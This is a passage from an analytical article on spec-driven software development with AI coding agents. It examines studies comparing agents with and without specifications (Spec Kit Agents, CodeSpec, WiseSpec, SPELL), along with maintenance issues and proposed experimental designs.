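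This is better than leaving the matter unmentioned, because anyone who builds Symphony knows they have to choose. An agent may still make the choice and document it, so the description of that choice is the most important part of the documentation for users to read.

The specification also contains at least one passage that two implementers could easily read differently. In the version included with OpenAI's announcement, an implementation that receives a request for user input may answer it, show it to an operator, resolve it automatically or end the run. A few lines later, there is an instruction to end the run immediately when an agent asks for input. This could be a rule for every implementation or part of the example policy that comes before it. Two implementations might well differ on this point, and comparing them would show a developer which sentence to clarify.

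Other parts record what the developer learned by running the program. For instance, Symphony restarts an agent's conversation after a limited number of turns because the accumulated context can otherwise leave the model stuck. By contrast, he considers the core idea, an orchestrator that keeps an agent running for every open task, useful but not enough to produce usable software. Someone who specified Symphony before building it would probably have left out the turn limit.

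### How tests narrow the results

The strongest results tend to come from projects with many ready-made tests. In *A Software Library with No Code*, Willison (2026) finds it "pretty astonishing" how far agents get with good language-independent tests. In one of his own examples, a developer had used coding agents and an existing public test suite to build JustHTML, a Python program that reads web pages. Willison then used Codex and GPT-5.2 to port it to JavaScript in 4.5 hours.

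Marron (2026), in *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, observes that the best recent results in fully automated development relied on either a complete formal specification, often as large and complex as the code, or an existing application to copy. An existing application can serve as an oracle, or source of correct answers, because developers can run it on any input and compare its output with the new program's, even for behavior nobody wrote down. Most new software has no oracle, so someone has to decide what the correct output is.

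A specification is harder to misread when it contains both prose and examples. The statement "amounts include tax" covers every order, but an agent might add the tax to a price that already includes it. An example with a price of €100, 20% tax and a total of €120 rules out that mistake for one order but doesn't cover orders in another currency. Agents sometimes write code that fits only the examples, so it helps to withhold a few from the agent and test its code against them.

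Tests can also leave open how a program should be built, so two programs can pass the same tests while one is much easier to change. *The Spec Driven Development Triangle* (Breunig, 2026) discusses a project in which agents built a C compiler for about $20,000. The agents reduced the share of failing tests to 1%, but then every fix broke something else. Breunig concludes that the remaining problems needed changes to the whole system instead of local repairs.

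### Upkeep when agents can rebuild the code

If people edit only the specification, correcting one sentence may lead an agent to remake every decision the specification leaves open. Suppose the order export's specification names the columns but not their sequence, and the first version puts the total in the third column. The accountant writes a spreadsheet formula that sums that column. A year later, the team corrects the tax calculation and regenerates the export with a newer model, which puts the order number third. The new export meets the specification and passes the tests, but the accountant's total is now a sum of order numbers. This is an example of Hyrum's law, the observation that once a program has enough users, each of its observable behaviors will have someone depending on it, whether or not anyone promised that behavior.

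Keeping the same model reduces such changes but doesn't rule them out. Tessl's beta produced different code when given the same specification again. Grynets and colleagues cite a study of 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's answers varied between identical requests even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to minimize randomness. Monperrus recommends fixing the model version and logging every run. This helps a team find out what happened, but eventually the team will want a better model or the provider will withdraw the old one.

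Each correction to a specification that other people implement creates more work. Breunig imagines someone who finds a bug in the Elixir version of whenwords and adds a line to the specification to prevent it, but that line might break the Ruby version or one built by another agent. Testing every change with four agents in 20 languages would take 80 builds. Whenwords needs only 125 tests per build, while the database SQLite has 51,445. Breunig says he wouldn't rely on a database that exists only as a specification.

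Support is also difficult because the publisher may be unable to reproduce a bug in code that a customer's own agent generated. To get a security fix, every user has to rebuild or repair their own version instead of installing an ordinary update. OpenAI doesn't plan to maintain Symphony as a product. A profile by Lossless Group quotes Symphony's instructions as calling the Elixir version a prototype for evaluation only and advising users to build their own hardened version. Breunig thinks libraries without code suit small utilities that people can implement once and forget, and expects larger ones to keep a reference implementation, a working version that shows what the specification means.

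A team can use its own previous version in this way. Before replacing the order export, it could run the old and new versions on the same real orders and examine each difference. Some would be intended, such as the corrected tax. Others would be mistakes, or changes that nobody had specified, like the moved column. The team could then add a sentence to the specification and a test for any behavior it wants to keep.

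This requires keeping the old code. Monperrus suggests that teams may treat generated files as build products and recreate them on demand instead of tracking each change. That works for a compiler's output, which developers can reproduce from the same source, but an agent may not produce the same program again. A team that discards the old export code therefore loses its only complete record of which column held the total.

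## Comparisons of agents with and without specifications

An agent can follow a specification fully and still produce no better software than it would have from a short request. To test whether specifications help, researchers have to give the same tasks to agents with and without one. In most comparisons from 2026, the agent wrote the specification itself, so the results reflect the agent's planning more than the effect of a person writing down what they want.

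### Spec Kit with and without its documents

*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) reports the comparison closest to everyday use of an SDD tool. The researchers gave agents running MiniMax-M2.5 in Claude Code 32 feature requests in five open-source projects. In one condition, the agent began coding straight from the request. In the other, it followed Spec Kit and first wrote a specification, a plan and a task list, which is what the paper means by SDD. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored each result from 1 to 5 on completeness, correctness, style and maintainability, and the researchers averaged the four scores.

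| Project | Straight to code | Documents first |
|---|---|---|
| FastAPI | 3.21 | 3.10 |
| Airflow | 3.75 | 3.35 |
| Dexter | 3.65 | 3.90 |
| Plausible Analytics | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Strapi | 3.25 | 3.61 |
| All 32 features | 3.46 | 3.51 |

Overall, writing the documents raised the score by only 0.05 points, a negligible difference. Scores fell in two projects and rose in three, but each project had only a few tasks, so these changes may be due to chance. The agents that wrote documents had up to 90 minutes per task, and the others had up to 40. Completed runs took about 24 minutes with the documents and 14 without them, though the two groups didn't always complete the same tasks.

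The researchers also tested automatic checks around each phase. Before a phase, a read-only search collects relevant files and conventions from the code base. Afterwards, a validator looks for problems such as a plan that mentions nonexistent files. The checks raised the score from 3.51 to 3.66 for agents that wrote documents, and from 3.46 to 3.50 for agents that went straight to code. Agents that skipped the documents but had the checks therefore did about as well as agents that wrote documents without the checks.

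The model's scores are also doubtful as a measure of quality. Human evaluators compared code from the document-first workflow with and without the checks for six tasks, without knowing which was which. Of their 60 votes, 19 favored the version without the checks, 8 favored the version with them, and 33 were ties. The judging model had scored the version with the checks 0.15 points higher. Since the human votes leaned the other way, a difference of 0.05 points in the model's scores is no evidence that specifications help.

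The paper also reports a rise from 56.5% to 58.2% on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real GitHub issues. The rise is not evidence about specifications either, because both versions of the agent skipped the documents on this benchmark. In the main experiment, Taghavi and Bhavani set the workflow to approve every plan automatically, so no person corrected a specification.

### Specifications that the agent writes and then runs

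*CodeSpec* reports larger gains from a different kind of specification, which consists of checks the agent can run on its code. The method has four steps:

1. The agent splits the request into smaller requirements.
2. For each requirement, it traces a path through the program from the feature's starting point to the visible result. It has to support each connection with evidence from both the request and the existing code.
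3. It turns the path into two sets of checks. Architecture checks find out whether the necessary parts exist, connect as planned and pass on the right data. Behavior checks run the code and examine its outputs, its handling of unusual cases and the changes it makes.
4. It writes the code and revises it until all the checks pass or it reaches a limit on the number of steps.

For the order export, an architecture check might confirm that the download button leads to the function that writes the CSV file. A behavior check might confirm that a customer without orders gets a file with only column headings.

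The researchers used FeatureBench, a benchmark of feature requests for existing projects. The table shows the results for its full set of 200 tasks, all run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Agent | Tests passed | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 37.1% | 18 | $0.11 |
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |

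CodeSpec's test pass rate was 8.8 percentage points higher than Claude Code's, and it solved five more tasks. However, the two differ in more than their use of specifications, so Mini-SWE-Agent, a minimal open-source agent, is probably a fairer comparison. On a smaller set of 30 tasks, CodeSpec without any specifications had the same pass rate, number of solved tasks and cost as Mini-SWE-Agent, so it appears to be built on that agent. Compared with Mini-SWE-Agent on 200 tasks, the specifications raised the pass rate by 6.5 points, the number of solved tasks by three and the cost by about three-quarters. The higher pass rate is fairly good evidence that the method helps agents make more progress on tasks, but the three additional solved tasks could easily be due to chance.

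The paper also claims that CodeSpec solved the most tasks in a set of 100, but its table gives 17 for CodeSpec and 24 for Mini-SWE-Agent. The 24 may be a typing error, since Mini-SWE-Agent solved only 25 tasks in the set of 200.

RTADev is more like the usual SDD tools because it writes its design as text, and it solved only one more task than Mini-SWE-Agent. On the 30 tasks, the researchers also compared CodeSpec with a version that kept its design as text. Where the instructions had 3,000 to 5,000 words, the original passed 71.8% of the tests and the text version 43.8%, though the size of the gap is uncertain with so few tasks. In one task, the text version and RTADev both identified the main parts of the feature but failed to connect some of them, for example by leaving out a necessary import. An agent can overlook such a connection in a long document, whereas a failed check reveals it.

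Looking at the existing code seems to matter a lot. On the same 30 tasks, CodeSpec passed 70.7% of the tests with evidence for each connection, 64.8% without that evidence and 62.6% without specifications. These differences are also uncertain, but they are consistent with the benefit of repository checks in Spec Kit Agents.

The checks can also be wrong, since a model writes them. Breaux and Singhal report that the best model solved only 20.2% of the whole-repository tasks in CodeSpecBench, a separate benchmark of how well models write executable specifications.

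Finally, every agent in the table already had detailed instructions. FeatureBench tasks average about 4,800 words, several times the length of a typical Spec Kit specification. The results therefore show the value of a second specification that the agent derives from the first, not the effect of giving an agent detailed requirements instead of a one-line request.

### Requirements reconstructed from the code

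*WiseSpec* (Tian, 2026) tested a similar idea on shorter descriptions, the GitHub issues in three versions of SWE-bench. WiseSpec searches the code base for relevant context and fills in a requirements form with nine main fields. It then writes code and tests from the form. If the code fails any of these tests, WiseSpec treats the failure as a sign of a conflict, omission or ambiguity in the requirements and revises them.

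Tian randomly selected 100 tasks from each version and used two models. A patch (a set of code changes) is usable if it can be applied to the project. The table compares WiseSpec with Claude Code, the strongest of its three competitors.

| Model and benchmark | Solved, Claude Code | Solved, WiseSpec | Usable patch, Claude Code | Usable patch, WiseSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Lite | 36% | 39% | 72% | 100% |
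| DeepSeek-V3.2, Verified | 46% | 51% | 77% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Pro | 24% | 35% | 84% | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus, Lite | 26% | 28% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen-Plus, Verified | 33% | 37% | 80% | 98% |
| Qwen-Plus, Pro | 20% | 26% | 77% | 99% |

WiseSpec solved more tasks in all six rows, but its usable patches weren't more likely to be correct. Across the table, 185 of Claude Code's 479 usable patches solved the task (39%), compared with 216 of WiseSpec's 590 (37%). Much of WiseSpec's advantage may therefore come from producing a usable patch more often, which could have little to do with better requirements. This isn't certain, because the tasks where Claude Code produced no usable patch may have been harder than average. Tian doesn't explain why so many of Claude Code's patches were unusable.

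With Claude Opus 4.8, WiseSpec solved 56% of the tasks from SWE-bench Pro and Claude Code solved 53%. With the weaker model DeepSeek-V3.2, WiseSpec's advantage on the same benchmark was 11 percentage points. Stronger models may therefore benefit less from WiseSpec, but a difference of three tasks in 100 is too small to tell.

WiseSpec also treats code that passes its own tests as a sign that the requirements are good. This check can reveal a requirement that contradicts itself, but not a misunderstanding that the agent has also built into its tests, such as reading "last month" as 30 days.

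### Why these gains involve no decision by a person

Neither CodeSpec nor WiseSpec involves asking anyone what they want. The benchmarks' tests already define the correct behavior, and the agents do better by inferring more of it from the request and the code, which is useful when those sources contain the necessary information.

If nobody has decided whether the export should include cancelled orders, however, the agent must make that choice itself, either when it writes the specification or when it codes. Writing the choice down gives a person the chance to notice and correct it, but nobody read the specifications in these experiments.

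Benchmark scores can therefore improve without a person deciding any more than before. A higher pass rate may be a good reason for a team to use CodeSpec, but it isn't evidence that the software follows the team's intent more closely on matters the request didn't mention.

### Does the agent need a specification, or only time to think?

When an agent writes its own specification, any benefit may come from thinking about the task before coding, which it can also do without a specification. An experiment described by InfoQ tested this with two strong AI assistants on ten groups of small programming tasks. The assistants succeeded in 59% of cases when they wrote the code directly, 95% when they first reasoned about unusual cases, and 92% when they first wrote a specification. If the experiment had compared only direct coding and specification writing, the whole gain would have seemed to come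 from specifications.

The results were different for a harder task, a banking service that had to satisfy 20 rules. A weak model passed 23.8% of the checks whether it wrote the code directly or wrote a specification and the code in response to a single prompt. It passed 45% when it wrote the specification first and implemented it in a separate step. This could mean that a specification helps more as a finished document than as the first half of a long answer. But the model also worked on the task twice, and the difference was not statistically significant with a sample of only four. A strong model gained only about two points from specifications because it already did very well without them.

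O'Connor (2026) tested a plan-first instruction as a side experiment in *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents*. The paper is about SPELL, a programming language in which a model writes the program that controls its own next steps. O'Connor told a SPELL agent running GPT-5.4 to research each task, plan, implement and verify its work, repeating these steps as needed. On 80 tasks from Terminal-Bench, he compared it with the same agent without the instruction, at three levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it acts).

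| Reasoning effort | Tasks solved only with the instruction | Tasks solved only without it | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | No net change | No net change | +56% |
| Medium | 8 | 4 | +6% |
| High | 5 | 2 | −7% |

With the instruction, the agent at low effort spent much more money to solve the same number of tasks. At high effort, it solved slightly more and spent less. Perhaps a model that thinks very little gains nothing from extra steps, while one that thinks a lot benefits from some structure. But O'Connor calls the effect on accuracy statistically ambiguous. If the instruction made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 4 would still occur about 39% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 5 to 2 about 45% of the time. The instruction also added research and verification, so even a clear improvement couldn't be attributed to planning alone.

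According to Breaux and Singhal, explicit plans can help agents resolve issues, but poor plans can make them do worse. This is a risk whenever an agent follows its own plan without review.

### Instruction files that save time and instruction files that waste it

Research on instruction files also seems mixed. Breaux and Singhal describe one study in which AGENTS.md files were associated with lower median running time and fewer output tokens, while agents completed their tasks about as well as before. In another, files with unnecessary requirements lowered the success rate and increased token use.

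The two results are compatible if the files had different contents. A line with the correct test command saves the agent a search, but a requirement to update three documents after every edit gives it more work and more opportunities for mistakes without helping it fix a bug. Teams probably have to judge instruction files line by line, and the same may be true of specifications. Extra requirements could do harm on a task like Böckeler's minor bug, for which Kiro wrote 16 acceptance criteria.

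However, a requirement may be important to a team even if an agent can pass a benchmark without it. Dillon and Varanasi's audit-log rule, for example, would make an agent use more time and tokens without raising its score, so it would look like a burden in a study that measures only benchmark success. Anyone deciding what to delete from an instruction file therefore needs to know why each line is there, as well as how it affects the agent's speed.

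### Comparing pull requests from real projects

Researchers can also compare outcomes in projects where developers chose whether to write requirements. Hill (2026) used 88,052 pull requests from 119 open-source repositories to test the claim that SDD reduces defects. According to Agarwal and colleagues, Hill identified SDD by signs such as a linked issue, a reference to a specification or design document, or structured requirements in the pull request's description.

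This definition is much broader than the one SDD tools use. A linked issue may contain only one sentence, such as "The export fails in Firefox". A developer who worked from a detailed Kiro specification may not mention it in the pull request. The signs also don't show whether anyone wrote the requirements before the code, or whether a coding agent read them. Agarwal and colleagues therefore say that Hill's results aren't directly comparable with theirs.

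A comparison of this kind also has to account for differences among projects and among changes. Teams that link their issues may also test more carefully, which would make spec-driven development look better than it is. But developers are more likely to write a design document for a difficult change, which also tends to produce more bugs, and that would make spec-driven development look worse. The two biases may not cancel out, and a large sample of pull requests doesn't remove them.

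The other studies that Agarwal and colleagues found are small. One covers a workflow in four projects, one covers a course with 14 students, and two cover frameworks that their makers tried on their own systems. These studies can show how people use specifications, but they are weak evidence of how much specifications improve software.

### An experiment with three groups

Agarwal and colleagues propose finding the source of the benefit by comparing developers who give the agent their specification, those who write one but withhold it, and those who write none.

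Suppose agents complete 65% of the tasks when they receive the specification, 60% when one was written but withheld from them, and 50% when none was written. The 10-point difference between 50% and 60% would be the effect of a developer having written a specification, and the 5-point difference between 60% and 65% would be the effect of the agent reading it. The researchers would repeat the tasks with several versions of a model to address a problem their interview participants had, which was that they couldn't tell whether specifications or newer models had made their agents more reliable.

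The proposal builds on research about "cognitive forcing", which found that people are less likely to rely uncritically on an AI system's output if they have to do something before accepting it. Writing down what an order export should contain could have this effect, because the developer has to decide whether to include cancelled orders before seeing a file that looks finished.

In this experiment, developers whose specification is withheld from the agent would still have to write a prompt, which may include decisions they made while writing the specification. This is part of the effect the researchers want to measure, but they should save the prompts to see which decisions reached the agent that way. If an agent helps draft the specification, another agent has to do the coding in a new session, because the first already has the text. Developers also need a different task in each condition,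 since they can't forget what they planned the first time.

A fourth group would help separate the effects of a person's intent from those of the agent's planning. One agent would write a specification that no person reads, and another would build from it, much as in Spec Kit Agents. If this group did as well as the one in which developers wrote or corrected the specification, the human contribution would have made no difference to the measured results.

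The measurement is difficult because ordinary hidden tests cover only the decisions the test writers thought of. Researchers could ask developers in advance what they want, but this would make even the group without specifications plan ahead. One solution is to give a client a fixed list of wishes and have the client answer questions without volunteering information. Researchers could then count how many wishes appear in the finished software.

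These comparisons would also need many tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the success rate from 50% to 60% at the usual significance level, each group would have to attempt nearly 400 independent tasks. Tasks by the same developer aren't fully independent, so the real number would be higher. Detecting a difference of five points would take about four times as many.

Completion rates would still not measure some benefits of specifications. In the review experiment that InfoQ described, people without a specification often couldn't tell whether the code's behavior was intentional. In 90 further reviews, language models found about 38% of the defects with or without the specification, but could link them to requirements only when they had it. A team that has to explain its software to an auditor may want a specification for this reason alone.

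Agarwal and colleagues also propose a narrower comparison of three kinds of acceptance criteria: those that people write, those that agents write and people review, and those that agents write without review. They would count the defects that tests based on each set miss. For the order export, this could show whether a product manager who spends a few minutes correcting the agent's criteria catches the misunderstanding about "last month" or approves it with the rest.
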